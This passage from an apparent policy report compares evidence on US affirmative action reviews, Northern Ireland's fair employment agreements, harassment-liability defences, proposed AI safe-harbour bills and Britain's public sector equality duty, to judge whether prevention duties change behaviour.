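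The dates are another weakness. Nearly a third of the employers that had faced a lawsuit, and 18% of those that had gone through a review, couldn't say when the first one happened, so Kalev and Dobbin estimated the year and assumed that later events were evenly spaced. Dating errors usually make an effect look smaller, and there were more of them for lawsuits. The main findings held when Kalev and Dobbin dropped the workplaces with estimated dates.

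### Paper plans and shallow reviews

Writing an affirmative action plan, as distinct from going through a review, had little effect. In Kalev and Dobbin's baseline model, employers that wrote plans had odds about 5% higher for white women and 4% higher for Black men, and no higher for Black women. Being a federal contractor had no positive effect after controlling for reviews and plans. Grievance procedures, which employers adopted partly to avoid lawsuits, were associated with slightly fewer Black managers. In a later review of the research, Dobbin and Kalev concluded that regulators and judges often approved compliance measures that had proven ineffective or worse.

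The reviews became less useful in the 1980s, although the text of the Order hardly changed. Ronald Reagan's administration halved the OFCCP's staff but increased the number of reviews, so each one became quicker and less demanding. The number of reviews was therefore a misleading measure of enforcement. Kalev and Dobbin report that debarments fell from 13 in 1977–80 to four in 1981–85. The number of people receiving back pay fell from 4,336 in 1980 to 499 in 1986.

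A 1991 survey that Kalev and Dobbin cite found that the severity of punishment did more than the certainty of detection to make managers comply. More frequent detection therefore doesn't seem to have made up for smaller penalties among employers, though in theory it can.

### What happened when contracts ended

If the reviews of the 1970s worked mainly because employers feared losing their contracts, the gains should have faded once an employer had no contract to lose, whereas they should have lasted if the reviews worked by changing routines. Kalev and Dobbin could not fully separate these explanations, but Miller's study helps to distinguish them.

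Miller used the same kind of EEOC reports for 1978 to 2004. His main sample followed 36,030 workplaces whose firms became contractors and later stopped, and he compared them with workplaces that never had contracts. Before the first contract, the Black share of staff followed the same trend in both groups. Within five years of the firms becoming contractors, it had risen by about 0.8 percentage points more than at the comparison workplaces. It rose by another 0.8 points in the five years after the last contract, and the gains were still visible more than a decade later.

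In a typical workplace of 170 people, a 0.8-point rise in the Black share of employees means one or two more Black employees. But Miller points out that a rise of 0.8 to 1.3 points across the whole US workforce would have closed the gap in joblessness between Black and white Americans.

Miller found that the gains lasted equally well among former contractors that later became contractors again and those that didn't, which suggests that firms didn't keep up their efforts just because they hoped to win another contract. He suspects that the Order led firms to invest in better ways of judging applicants, such as by training personnel specialists, developing job tests or building links with schools and employment agencies. Once a firm has paid for these, it has little reason to abandon them. His evidence for this explanation is only suggestive, but it fits Kalev and Dobbin's account of lasting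 routines.

Miller's results also cast doubt on an earlier conclusion that the Order did almost nothing after 1980. Researchers had usually compared current contractors with other firms, many of which were former contractors. Only about 35% of the workplaces Miller studied were still contractors a year after first becoming one. If former contractors keep their gains, comparing them with current contractors understates the Order's effect. The same problem may explain why Kalev and Dobbin found no benefit from contractor status itself.

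### The end of the Executive Order

The duty appears to have stopped working by the 2000s. Amano-Patiño, Aramburu and Contractor (2022), in *Is Affirmative Action in Employment Still Effective in the 21st Century?*, linked contracts and audits to records of individual workers in 18 states and the District of Columbia. They found that becoming a contractor between 2001 and 2014 had no significant effect on a firm's share of minority workers. To isolate the effect of having to write a plan, they also compared contracts on either side of the $50,000 threshold, and again found no significant effect. The largest effect within their margin of error was an increase of only about 0.3% in the minority share.

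Audits had no significant effect either, with an upper limit of about 0.4%. This is evidence against the idea that inspection alone makes a prevention duty work. Amano-Patiño and colleagues also found no effect at firms where the share of a protected group was less than 80% of its share among available workers, so the result isn't explained by firms having nothing left to fix. Their revised paper describes a ["disconnect"|S7] at audited workplaces between following the law as written and making changes that affected the workforce.

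Amano-Patiño and colleagues see this as box-ticking that weak enforcement allowed. The OFCCP's staff shrank by 28% between 2001 and 2010, and it reviewed only about 1% of contractors a year. A congressional watchdog questioned 24 contractors, and 20 said they used outside help, such as consultants and lawyers, to work out which rules applied to them. An AI regulator would have to look beyond developers' documents even if it examined every frontier developer.

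Donald Trump revoked the Order in January 2025. His replacement order ended the OFCCP's power to check contractors' affirmative action plans, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Order Forces Contractors to Weigh Bias Risk With DEI Fears* (2025). The agency paused its audits that month and later closed all pending ones, according to Mondaq's *Department of Labor EEO Updates*. In 2026 the government removed the regulations that implemented the Order. Title VII remains in force, as the law firm Duane Morris notes in *OFCCP Finalizes Three Rules Resetting Federal Contractor Affirmative Action Requirements*.

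Lawsuits therefore outlasted the review duty, although the duty had achieved more at its best. A president created the duty by order, so a later president could end it the same way, whereas only Congress can repeal Title VII. Even before 2025, Kalev and Dobbin had found that the effect of reviews depended on who was president much more than the effect of lawsuits did. Putting a prevention duty in a statute protects it from sudden repeal, but a hostile or indifferent government can still leave the regulator short of staff.

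### Northern Ireland's agreements with employers

Northern Ireland first relied on complaints to deal with employment discrimination, and added duties to prevent it when complaints proved inadequate. Catholics and Protestants there tended to work for different employers, and Catholic unemployment was two to three times as high as Protestant unemployment. According to Fitzpatrick (2014), an official at the Equality Commission for Northern Ireland, the Fair Employment Act of 1976 relied on complaints and investigations. After an official review in 1987, a new Act in 1989 required employers to act on their own initiative.

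Employers covered by the 1989 Act had to register with a regulator and monitor how many Catholics and Protestants they employed. They also had to review their workforces regularly to see whether both communities had "fair participation", judged against the suitably qualified people available in the area. If not, they had to take remedial action (McCrudden, Muttarak and colleagues, *Affirmative Action without Quotas in Northern Ireland*). The regulator published each employer's figures by name every year, so anyone could see which firms employed almost nobody from one community.

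The regulator used the figures to choose employers to investigate, and negotiated agreements with many of them. A typical agreement committed the employer to advertise jobs formally, welcome applications from the under-represented community, and meet numerical goals by set dates. Agreements could not require quotas or allow the employer to prefer a weaker candidate because of religion. About two-thirds of the agreements were voluntary. The regulator used legally enforceable ones when it couldn't get a satisfactory voluntary one.

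Muttarak, Hamill and colleagues (2013), in *Does affirmative action work?*, tested the effect of the agreements using the annual returns from 1990 to 2005. Like Kalev and Dobbin, they used fixed-effects models, which compare each employer with itself over time. Workforces became more mixed across Northern Ireland, but the under-represented community gained more at employers with agreements than at those without. The benefit was confined to medium-sized employers and certain industries.

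In preliminary results from the same research, published in 2009, McCrudden and colleagues found that voluntary agreements had significant effects on both Catholic and Protestant under-representation, and improved access to professional and managerial jobs as well as total employment. Legally enforceable agreements had no significant effect. They also found that discrimination cases had no lasting effect on individual employers, even though the tribunal that heard the cases could award unlimited compensation.

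Employers that signed agreements voluntarily were probably more willing to change in the first place, since the regulator reserved compulsion for the reluctant ones. McCrudden and colleagues also suggest that the regulator's power to impose an agreement made employers readier to accept a voluntary one. The success of voluntary agreements therefore does not show that prevention duties work better without legal force. McCrudden and colleagues attribute that success partly to senior managers who had come to believe in the reforms, because junior staff always have some discretion over how to apply a procedure.

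The MacBride Principles, which had no legal force in Northern Ireland, did worse. From 1984, American campaigners pressed US companies with subsidiaries there to sign the principles, which included similar commitments on recruitment. Signatories reported every year to an independent monitor, and those that failed to carry out the principles risked losing contracts with some American cities and states. McCrudden and colleagues found no sign of a lasting effect. They suggest that American subsidiaries may already have had more professional personnel departments, leaving less to improve.

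Public bodies in Northern Ireland also have a different kind of duty. Section 75 of the Northern Ireland Act 1998 requires them to have due regard to the need to promote equality of opportunity across religion, political opinion, sex, race, disability and several other characteristics. The due regard standard also applies to public bodies in Great Britain. Like Ireland's duty, it requires proper consideration but no particular result.

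The fair employment duty produces a figure that a regulator can compare with the local labour market, and an employer must act if its figure is poor. Section 75 applies to everything a public body does, so no single figure can show whether the body is complying. It is much easier to check that officials assessed a policy's effects than to tell whether the assessment changed the policy. Duties on AI developers to assess catastrophic risks resemble Section 75 in this respect, even where they demand more than due regard.

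### Whether the reviews caused the gains

Regulators did not choose employers at random, which makes all of these results harder to interpret. The OFCCP said it targeted employers that lagged behind others in their industry and area. Some of them might have improved without a review, since an unusually bad year is often followed by a better one. But the targeting may have been cruder in practice. Miller cites a 1975 government report, which found that early reviews mainly targeted large employers, and Kalev and Dobbin cite evidence that reviewers did not necessarily pick the worst employers.

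Comparing each workplace with itself removes the effect of permanent differences between employers, but not of changes that happen to coincide with a review, such as the arrival of a reforming chief executive. Kalev and Dobbin looked for signs of such changes in the years before a first lawsuit and found none. The test they describe concerns lawsuits, but a test was at least as necessary for reviews. Miller's evidence is stronger on this point because his workplaces showed no unusual trend before their first contract, and the government awarded nearly all contracts without considering the race of a company's staff. But his evidence covers all the duties that came with a contract, not reviews alone.

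General trends are a less serious problem for the American studies, because their estimates compare changes at reviewed workplaces with changes at other workplaces in the same years. White men's average share of management in Kalev and Dobbin's sample fell from 82% in 1971 to 61% in 2002, and much of that fall would have happened without any reviews.

In Northern Ireland, wider trends are harder to rule out as the cause. Employers without agreements also became more mixed, and McCrudden and colleagues think the programme may have influenced them too. The end of the armed conflict could also have made workplaces more mixed by making people more willing to work among the other community. A growing supply of Catholic workers could explain Catholic gains, but not Protestant gains at employers where Protestants had been scarce. The gains by both communities make the evidence for the agreements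 more convincing.

A reviewed company may also improve its figures by hiring a Black manager away from a competitor, which leaves the national total unchanged. Kalev and Dobbin expected contractors to compete for the same candidates, and found fewer white and Black women in management where contractors made up more of the industry. The effect on the whole economy was therefore probably smaller than the effect on reviewed employers.

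### Representation as a measure of discrimination

All of these studies measure who holds the jobs, not how much employers discriminate. Leonard distinguishes whether affirmative action raised Black employment from the more difficult question of whether it reduced or induced discrimination. An employer can improve its figures by recruiting more widely, treating applicants fairly, or discriminating against someone else. It can also give existing staff grander job titles. Kalev and Dobbin checked for this by removing workplaces with suspiciously large increases, and their results held. But their data could not show whether women and Black people rose beyond the lower ranks of management.

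The choice of measure also favours reviews over lawsuits. Reviewers told employers to improve their figures, while a lawsuit is meant to stop discrimination or compensate its victim. If a court orders back pay for a woman whose employer underpaid her, the law has worked, but the share of women in management stays the same. McCrudden and colleagues also note that in Northern Ireland, wider advertising and outreach may have done more for representation than fairer treatment of people who already applied.

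The evidence that thorough reviews opened jobs to excluded groups is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they prevented more discrimination than lawsuits did.

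## Harassment liability with a defence for prevention efforts in the United States

Courts can also build prevention into liability by accepting as a defence that the defendant took care before the harm occurred. The US Supreme Court did this for sexual harassment at work in two June 1998 cases, *Faragher v. City of Boca Raton* and *Burlington Industries v. Ellerth*. The case still comes only after a worker has been harassed and sues, but the employer can defend itself with evidence of what it did to prevent harassment.

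Beth Ann Faragher worked as a lifeguard for the city of Boca Raton, Florida, between 1985 and 1990, while at college. According to the Supreme Court's opinion, two of her supervisors repeatedly touched female lifeguards and made lewd remarks. She alleged that one supervisor told her to date him or clean the toilets for a year. The city had adopted a harassment policy in 1986 but never circulated it among the lifeguards. She sued for nominal damages, and the trial judge awarded her one dollar. An appeals court overturned the judgment against the city, and the Supreme Court restored it by seven votes to two.

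### How the defence works

The Court started from vicarious liability, under which an employer is liable for an employee's wrong even if the employer did nothing wrong itself. Supervisors can harass people partly because of the power their employer gives them, and an employer can screen, train and monitor supervisors more easily than ordinary staff. But an earlier ruling had held that employers are not automatically liable for harassment by supervisors. The Court considered making them liable only when a supervisor openly used his authority, for example by threatening someone's job. It decided that this line would be too hard for judges to draw, because subordinates know what a supervisor can do to them without hearing a threat. Instead, it created a defence, partly to encourage employers to prevent harassment.

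A court applies the rule in four steps:

1. The worker proves that a supervisor with authority over her created a hostile environment, which means harassment serious enough to change her conditions of employment. The employer is then liable unless it has a defence.
2. The court asks whether the harassment led to a "tangible employment action", such as dismissal, demotion or an undesirable reassignment. If it did, the defence is unavailable, however good the employer's policies were.
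3. If it did not, the employer must prove that it took reasonable care to prevent harassment and to correct it promptly.
4. The employer must also prove that the worker unreasonably failed to use its procedures or to avoid the harm in some other way.

Boca Raton failed at the third step because it hadn't circulated its policy or kept track of its supervisors' conduct, and the policy did not assure lifeguards that they could complain to someone other than the harasser. The Court did not require a written policy in every case, since a small employer might prevent harassment informally. In his dissent, Justice Clarence Thomas argued that without a tangible employment action, a worker should have to prove that the employer was negligent. He pointed out that the city's personnel director had investigated quickly once a complaint reached him.

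An employer that did everything right is still liable if the worker complained promptly, because it has to prove both the third and the fourth steps. But most harassed workers never complain, and the Court said that failing to use a complaint procedure would normally satisfy the fourth step. An employer is therefore legally protected by a procedure that its workers don't use, even if they are afraid to use it.

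In economic terms, the defence moves employers from strict liability towards negligence, with the burden of proof on the employer. Negligence loses its advantage as an incentive if courts cannot tell careful employers from careless ones.

### Programmes that came before the rulings

Most of the policies, training and complaint procedures found in almost every large American firm came before the defence, although it often gets credit for them. By 1997, according to Dobbin and Kalev, 95% of American companies had grievance procedures for harassment and 75% had mandatory training for all employees. The EEOC had urged employers to take preventive steps since 1980, and in 1990 it called for complaint procedures.

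The rulings gave firms with these programmes a strong reason to keep them, and other firms a reason to adopt them. By 2002, 98% of the 805 employers in *The promise and peril of sexual harassment programs*, by Dobbin and Kalev (2019), had grievance procedures. In that sample, 82% trained managers and 64% trained other employees. The Supreme Court gave legal weight to measures that companies had already chosen, without evidence that those measures reduced harassment.

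### Edelman's theory of symbolic compliance

The sociologist and law professor Lauren Edelman developed a theory of how this happens, most fully in *Working Law* (2016). She called it legal endogeneity, because the organisations a law regulates help decide what the law means.

The process begins with a vague law, Title VII, which bans discrimination but doesn't list the steps an employer must take to comply. Employers respond by creating visible structures, such as equality offices, written policies and grievance procedures. *The Sorry State of Civil Rights*, Dobbin's review of Edelman's book, describes how personnel managers and consultants exaggerate the legal risk to sell these measures to executives. Once most large employers have them, they look like ordinary good management, and defence lawyers present them in court as evidence of good faith. Judges mention them occasionally, then treat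 them as relevant, and eventually accept them as a defence. Other employers learn from the rulings that having the structures is enough.

In Edelman's account, the standard for compliance itself changes, so a company with an ineffective procedure may sincerely believe that it has complied. This is worse than ordinary box-ticking, in which a company deceives a regulator who still applies the right standard. Workers' lawyers may also believe that the company has complied, and Dobbin reports Edelman's finding that they advise clients to drop cases when the employer can point to a diversity programme.

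### Evidence from court decisions

Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011), in *When organizations rule*, tested the theory on a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. They defined deference as a judge using a structure to infer that the employer had not discriminated, without examining whether the structure was adequate. Deference became more common over time and was most likely when the workers suing had little power.

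Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015), in *When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose*, used the same opinions to examine who won. Trained law students had coded how judges treated 45 types of structure. In the district courts, where cases begin, the share of opinions in which judges deferred at least once rose from 20–30% in the 1970s and 1980s to more than 35% by 1999. In the appeals courts, it rose from zero before 1980 to almost 30% by the mid-1990s.

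Each structure that a judge deferred to without examining it reduced the employee's odds of at least a partial victory by about two-thirds, after controlling for factors including the type of claim, the stage of the case and the judge's politics. An employee with a 50% chance would have a 25% chance after one instance of deference, compared with about 23% if the judge had examined the structure and found it adequate. Unexamined structures therefore protected employers nearly as well as those that judges had found adequate.

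Krieger and colleagues' starkest example is *Leopold v. Baccarat*, a harassment case from 2000. The employer's policy told the worker to report harassment to her immediate supervisor, who was the man she accused, and it did not promise to protect her from retaliation. The judge acknowledged both defects but ruled for the employer, writing that "the law is very clear that any reasonable policy will do". Boca Raton had lost two years earlier partly because its policy had the same defect in its reporting procedure.

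Other judges examined employers' explanations more closely. In a 1986 case, a power company said it had refused to promote a woman because of its rule against employing relatives. The court ruled in her favour, finding that the company had often ignored the rule for men whose wives worked there and that promoting her would not have broken it anyway.

The figures do not prove that deference made employers win, because a judge may decide for the employer on other grounds and then cite its policies as justification. Krieger and colleagues found that the pattern held when they compared opinions by the same judge, and that it was stronger among liberal judges, who otherwise favoured employees more. That makes a simple political explanation unlikely. But none of their controls measures how strong each claim was. A judge facing a weak claim has little reason to examine the employer's procedures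 closely, so weak claims could produce both deference and victories for employers.

The sample also provides little evidence of how courts have applied the 1998 defence, because it ends in 1999 and only 15% of the opinions involved a hostile environment. Judges were more likely to defer to these structures in cases of intentional discrimination, where no Supreme Court ruling had made them a defence. Their deference therefore didn't depend on *Faragher*, and a legislature could not prevent it merely by leaving a formal defence out of the law.

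### Which programmes helped women

If judges accept harassment programmes without checking them, it matters whether the programmes work. Dobbin and Kalev's 2019 study followed the 805 employers from 1971 to 2002. It used the same method as their research on compliance reviews, comparing each employer before and after it adopted a harassment programme.

They measured success by the share of women in management. Harassment often makes women leave their jobs, so a programme that reduces it should keep more women in line for promotion. The results varied with how many managers were already women.

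| Programme | All employers | Employers with the fewest women managers (under 6.7%) | Employers with the most (over 37.5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grievance procedure | Asian-American women fell | Black, Hispanic and Asian-American women fell | Hispanic women rose; weak evidence that white women fell |
| Training for managers | White, Black and Asian-American women rose | White women rose by about 16% | Black, Hispanic and Asian-American women rose by 14–16% |
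| Training for other employees | White women fell | No gains | White women fell |

The percentages are relative changes, so the gains were smaller than they may appear. If white women held 5% of management jobs, a 16% increase would raise their share to 5.8%.

Dobbin and Kalev think grievance procedures backfire because women who complain often face retaliation and gain little. In a survey of federal workers that they cite, 66% of the women who filed complaints faced retaliation, and other research finds that employers seldom move or remove the harasser. Training for ordinary employees usually lists forbidden behaviour, which treats men as suspects. In laboratory studies, men with a high propensity to harass often scored even higher on that measure after such training. Training for managers treats them as allies and teaches them to notice harassment and intervene.

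However, the study measures women's share of management rather than harassment itself, and that share also depends on whom a firm hires and promotes. Manager training might have raised it simply by signalling that the firm takes equality seriously. Dobbin and Kalev tested this by looking at diversity training for managers, which should send the same signal, and found no similar benefit. Timing is a more serious problem, as with the compliance reviews. A firm may introduce a grievance procedure in response to a harassment scandal, and women may then leave because of the scandal.

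In a 1980 survey, when training was almost unknown in the federal workforce, 42% of women working there said they had experienced harassment in the previous two years. By 1987 three-quarters of federal workers had received training, but the share of women reporting harassment was still 42%, and in 1994 it was 44%. The large fall that Rosenfeld found between 1987 and 2016 therefore seems to have come after 1994, long after training had become routine. The programmes may have taken years to work, but the delay makes it hard to credit them with much of the fall.

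### Procedures that seem to help

Edelman's theory allows that some structures may work. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), a discussion of her book, raises the question of when symbolic structures might be effective. Manager training is the best-supported candidate, and Dobbin and Kalev suggest offering similar training to everyone. An analysis of several campus studies found that training students to intervene as bystanders made them more willing to do so and more likely to help. Army trainees who took such a course were more likely to report four months later that they had stepped in to stop an assault or stalking.

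Grievance procedures may also work better with a different design. An independent ombudsperson can hear a complaint in confidence and explain the options before the victim commits to a formal dispute. Some online systems let a victim record a complaint but hold it back until someone else accuses the same person. There is less evidence for these alternatives than there is against ordinary procedures.

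Women in the US armed forces who thought their leaders made an honest effort to stop harassment considered training and grievance procedures more effective, and reported less harassment. Krieger and colleagues add that structures do improve women's and minorities' access to management when they set concrete goals and someone holds the organisation to those goals, as in the agreements federal contractors made after compliance reviews.

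The 1998 defence does not directly reward any of these differences. A court could consider them when deciding whether an employer took reasonable care. But the part of the defence that depends on the worker not having complained gives employers the most credit for having a grievance procedure, which had some of the worst results.

### Safe harbours for AI developers

Legislators have proposed a similar bargain for AI, called a safe harbour, which limits a developer's liability if the developer meets conditions set in advance, such as obtaining a certificate or publishing a safety plan. Fathom argues that experts, rather than judges and juries, should set and update the standard of care.

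Fathom sponsored California's SB 813, according to ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*. Under the March 2025 version, the state's attorney general would have approved private organisations to certify AI models and applications. According to the law firm Pillsbury, certification would have given a developer a defence against claims for injury and property damage, unless the developer intentionally caused the harm. The California Senate Judiciary Committee called this defence "civil immunity" in *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025).

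Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, then weakened the protection. By May 2025, according to an analysis for the California Senate Appropriations Committee, the bill gave certified developers a rebuttable presumption, meaning a court would assume they had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. The committee held the bill back that month. McNerney removed the presumption in January 2026, and the governor signed a much milder law on 9 September, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026).

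CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) gives a state agency until January 2028 to set criteria for recognising independent verification organisations, which assess the risks of AI systems. Developers do not have to hire one. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

Illinois's SB 3444 would go much further. Senator Bill Cunningham introduced it in February 2026, and OpenAI backed it, according to *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (Tolomia, 2026). According to the summary in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), a frontier developer would not be liable for "critical harms", a category that covers catastrophes, if it did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. It could also meet the publication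 condition by agreeing to follow the European Union's safety requirements or by making a suitable agreement with a federal agency.

Anthropic supported a rival bill, SB 3261, which would require developers to publish safety and child protection plans and make them liable for certain serious harms to children. Experts told Fortune (2026) that SB 3444 was unlikely to pass. The Senate sent SB 3444 back to its Assignments committee on 22 May 2026 without having passed it, according to the Illinois General Assembly.

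| Rule | What the defendant must show | Who judges its precautions | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Faragher* defence | Reasonable care, and a worker who unreasonably failed to use its procedures | The court | No liability |
| SB 813, March 2025 | A certificate in force when the injury happened | A private certifier | A defence to injury and damage claims |
| SB 813, May 2025 | The same | A private certifier, then the court if the victim contests it | The court presumes reasonable care |
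| SB 813, as signed | An audit that followed a recognised standard | The court | Evidence only |
| SB 3444 | A published protocol and report, and no intent or recklessness | The court, but only for intent or recklessness | No liability for critical harms |

SB 3444 has the weakest test in the table, because a careless developer could still escape liability. The hypothetical developer with $30 billion in assets could remove its entire expected liability of $150 million by publishing a plan that cost $1 million to write. Unless a court found its conduct reckless, liability would give it no reason to spend anything on preventing the catastrophe.

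Illinois would also get little in return. California already requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, so the companies with the most dangerous models would receive protection largely for something they have to do anyway.

Requiring a certificate is better than requiring publication if the certifier tests the model and can refuse to approve it. But under the first version of SB 813, victims could have lost their claims because a certifier was too lenient, and developers would have had a reason to choose lenient certifiers. The signed law forbids verification organisations from accepting fees that depend on the result, though they can still take payment from the companies they assess.

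The harassment defence depends partly on what the victim could have done to avoid the harm. People hurt by an AI-assisted cyberattack usually have no relationship with the developer and no complaint procedure to use, so a similar defence for developers would have to rest entirely on the quality of their own precautions. It would therefore be more important for a court or regulator to examine those precautions.

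California's final wording allows this but does not ensure it. According to Dobbin, grievance procedures were also relevant but not conclusive before 1998, and judges gradually gave them more weight. An audit of a frontier model is harder for judges to assess than a complaint procedure, so they will be more tempted to accept it without scrutiny. Courts could resist that temptation more easily if the law required auditors to disclose what they tested, what they could not test and which problems the developer left unfixed.

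## The equality duty on public bodies in Great Britain

Public bodies in Great Britain have to consider equality whenever they make a decision. If one fails to, a court can overturn its decision without proof that it harmed anyone. The duty therefore applies much earlier than the American harassment defence. But like Northern Ireland's Section 75, it only requires public bodies to consider equality properly. Its record helps show whether making an organisation consider a danger changes what it does.

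### From the Lawrence inquiry to section 149

In 1993 a group of white youths murdered Stephen Lawrence, a Black teenager, in south-east London. The police mishandled the investigation, and an inquiry led by Sir William Macpherson, a retired judge, concluded in 1999 that institutional racism was one of the reasons. Macpherson defined this as an organisation's collective failure to serve people properly because of their colour, culture or ethnic origin, a failure that can result from thoughtlessness as well as hostility. Individual complaints are poorly suited to such a failure because there may be no single culprit.

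Parliament responded with the Race Relations (Amendment) Act 2000. From 2001, the Act required public authorities to have due regard to the need to eliminate racial discrimination and to promote equal opportunity and good race relations. Similar duties on disability and gender followed in 2006 and 2007.

Section 149 of the Equality Act 2010 replaced all three in April 2011. A public authority must now have due regard to the need to:

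- eliminate discrimination, harassment and victimisation;
- advance equality of opportunity between people who share a protected characteristic and people who do not;
- foster good relations between those groups.

Eight characteristics count for this purpose: race, sex, disability, age, sexual orientation, religion or belief, gender reassignment, and pregnancy or maternity. The Act lists nearly 200 authorities and types of authority, including the police and the armed forces, according to *The Public Sector Services Test*, legal advice that the Fairness and Meritocracy Commission wrote for the Conservative Party in 2026. The duty also applies to private organisations when they exercise public functions.

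### How courts apply "due regard"

The Supreme Court considered the duty in *Hotak v Southwark* (2015), a group of cases about homeless people. *The effectiveness of the race and disability public sector equality duties* (Neckles, 2015) reproduces the key passages. Officials must apply the duty "in substance, with rigour, and with an open mind", but they decide how much weight equality deserves. If they have considered it properly, a judge cannot overrule them just for giving it less weight than the judge would have.

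One of the homeless men, Mr Kanu, had a disability, but a council officer had decided he was not vulnerable enough to have priority for housing. The court overturned her decision for other reasons but held that she had complied with the equality duty, because in her letter she examined each aspect of his disability and how homelessness would affect it. She also mentioned the duty, though she got the name of the Act wrong. The court gave this mention little weight and doubted that a passing reference could have made up for a poor assessment.

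In an earlier case, *Pieretti v Enfield*, an officer decided that a couple had made themselves homeless deliberately by not paying their rent. The Court of Appeal found that she breached the disability duty by not looking further into evidence that the applicant might be disabled. An authority can therefore breach the duty by failing to investigate, as well as by ignoring what it already knows.

In these cases, British judges examined what lay behind the paperwork more closely than many American judges do when an employer produces a harassment policy. According to the Fairness and Meritocracy Commission, public bodies most often lose cases because of failings such as assessing a policy after adopting it, using boilerplate text, overlooking a protected group, and leaving the thinking to officials when a minister makes the decision.

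Most bodies record their thinking in an equality impact assessment. These assessments typically go through the protected characteristics one at a time, as the Office for Equality and Opportunity's *Draft equality impact assessment* (2026) does for a bill on conversion practices. The general duty does not require such a document, but an authority without one may struggle to persuade a court that it considered equality at the right time.

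### The duties to publish

Ministers have added more detailed rules, called specific duties, which differ between the three nations. Blackham (2021), in *Positive Equality Duties*, compares them.

| | England | Wales | Scotland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals | At least one objective every four years | Objectives and a strategic equality plan | A set of outcomes every four years, with progress reports every two |
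| Assessing the effects of policies | No specific duty | Required | Required |
| Involving the people affected | No specific duty | Required | Required when setting outcomes |
| Publishing staff data | Bodies with at least 150 employees | Required | Required |

In 2012 the Equality and Human Rights Commission, the national regulator, found that only half of public authorities in England had published enough information to meet their obligations. In Scotland, 96% had published a progress report in 2015. Blackham suggests that the more detailed Scottish rules encouraged compliance. That is plausible, but the English check came only a year after the duty began, and the regulator had monitored Scottish authorities repeatedly since 2013.

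Blackham's evidence that organisations seldom publish such information voluntarily is stronger. In a 2014 survey of 855 British employers outside the public sector, 63% called equal pay for men and women a high or fairly high priority, but only 4% had reported their gender pay gap even to their own staff. Among those that had not formally reviewed the gap, 89% said they had no need to because they already paid equally. In 2017 a British campaign asked employers to publish the ages of their workers, and ten had done so by June 2018.

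Publication alone does not improve anything. Blackham adapts a theory of transparency in which people read the information and change their behaviour, and the organisation notices and improves to win them back. This can work on a shop or an employer, but someone who depends on state benefits can't switch to another benefits agency. Bystanders whom an AI model might hurt can't put this pressure on its developer either, because they aren't its customers.

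Blackham therefore argues that requiring organisations to publish information is not enough. The information must be comparable between organisations and easy to find, and the people affected must have a part in interpreting it. Someone must also enforce the duty, and legislators must keep fixing its gaps.

### Enforcement by courts and the regulator

Anyone with a "sufficient interest" in a decision can ask the High Court to review it. If the authority has breached the duty, the court can declare that the authority broke the law, or quash the decision so that the authority has to make it again. The duty doesn't give anyone a right to sue for compensation.

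Neckles analysed 136 cases in England up to July 2014 about the race and disability duties, including their successors under section 149. Claimants won 45, or 33%. In the High Court and tribunals, they won 24% of cases about race and 32% of those about disability, but 65% of the 20 cases that involved both.

These figures do not show how often public bodies comply, because people challenge only some decisions and an authority with a weak case may back down before judgment. Winning in court also does not guarantee that the authority will change its decision. In *Bracking* (2013), the Court of Appeal quashed the government's decision to close the Independent Living Fund, which helped severely disabled people live at home, because the minister had not properly considered the effect on them. The government reconsidered and closed the fund in 2015.

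The Equality and Human Rights Commission can also assess whether a body is complying, issue a compliance notice and ask a court to enforce it. The Commission doesn't need a complaint to act, but it can still act too late to prevent harm. In 2020 it found that the Home Office had not properly considered how its "hostile environment" immigration measures would affect Black members of the Windrush generation, who had settled in Britain decades earlier. By then, people with the right to live in Britain had lost jobs and homes, and the government had deported some of them. The Home Office implemented the Commission's recommendations, including training for all its staff, in 2024.

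### What public bodies said about the duty

For *The Public Sector Equality Duties* (2007), the consultancy Schneider-Ross sent a questionnaire to 1,300 public bodies and received 113 replies. Half of the respondents said the race duty had led to a real breakthrough in how they thought about race equality, and half said it concentrated too much on processes and not enough on outcomes.

Respondents were more confident about their procedures than about results. While 83% agreed that the duty had taken race equality beyond personnel policy, only 32% believed that the outcomes of their services had improved. Similarly, 66% had set measurable goals for awareness and commitment within the organisation, but only 37% had set them for service outcomes. Only 13 respondents could estimate any of the costs.

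Fewer than one in ten bodies replied, and those that did were probably more interested in equality than the rest. Schneider-Ross also studied eight organisations in depth, but chose them partly for their record of success. One was Transport for London, which helped to pay for the research.

In 2011 the Equality and Human Rights Commission published a study by the polling company Ipsos MORI of schools in England and Wales. Schools credited the duties with better access to facilities, higher aspirations, narrower gaps in performance and more participation in sport. Researchers could measure some of these, such as exam results, independently. But the study relied on what schools reported, and a school that introduced an equality scheme while its results were already improving could easily credit the scheme with the improvement.

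The government was more sceptical, and in 2012, a year after the duty began, it ordered a review of section 149 as part of a campaign to reduce red tape. According to Local Government Lawyer's *Authorities must not 'gold plate' public sector equality duty, says review*, the review's chair, Rob Hayward, reported in 2013 that "in far too many cases" his group found useless bureaucratic practices. Public bodies were collecting sensitive personal details without a good reason and demanding equality data from small firms that wanted contracts.

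The group found box-ticking, but said it was too early to judge whether the duty was working. It recommended clearer guidance and a full evaluation in 2016. According to the Fairness and Meritocracy Commission, that evaluation has never taken place.

Dougan (2013), in *Jewel in the crown, or just red tape?*, doubts that the review group paid enough attention to case studies of benefits in research the government had commissioned. She also points out that the group complained of too few examples of improved outcomes, yet its chapter on the specific duties did not examine the equality objectives that English bodies had to publish. Critics and supporters of the duty both relied mainly on examples, and neither had measured what would have happened without it.

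### Measured change in Scotland

The Equality and Human Rights Commission's *Effectiveness of the PSED Specific Duties in Scotland* (2018) applied a stricter test. Researchers from the Coalition for Racial Equality and Rights, a Scottish charity, examined 120 public authorities and found 80 whose reports they could compare over four years. They followed 610 equality outcomes these authorities had set in 2013, and counted progress only if figures, or testimony from the people affected, showed a benefit to a protected group.

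For example, an authority that wanted more disabled people to take part in public consultations counted the people who requested its leaflets. This did not qualify, because someone can request a leaflet and still be unable to take part. Another authority surveyed girls to find out how many had changed their choice of school subjects after a campaign, which did qualify.

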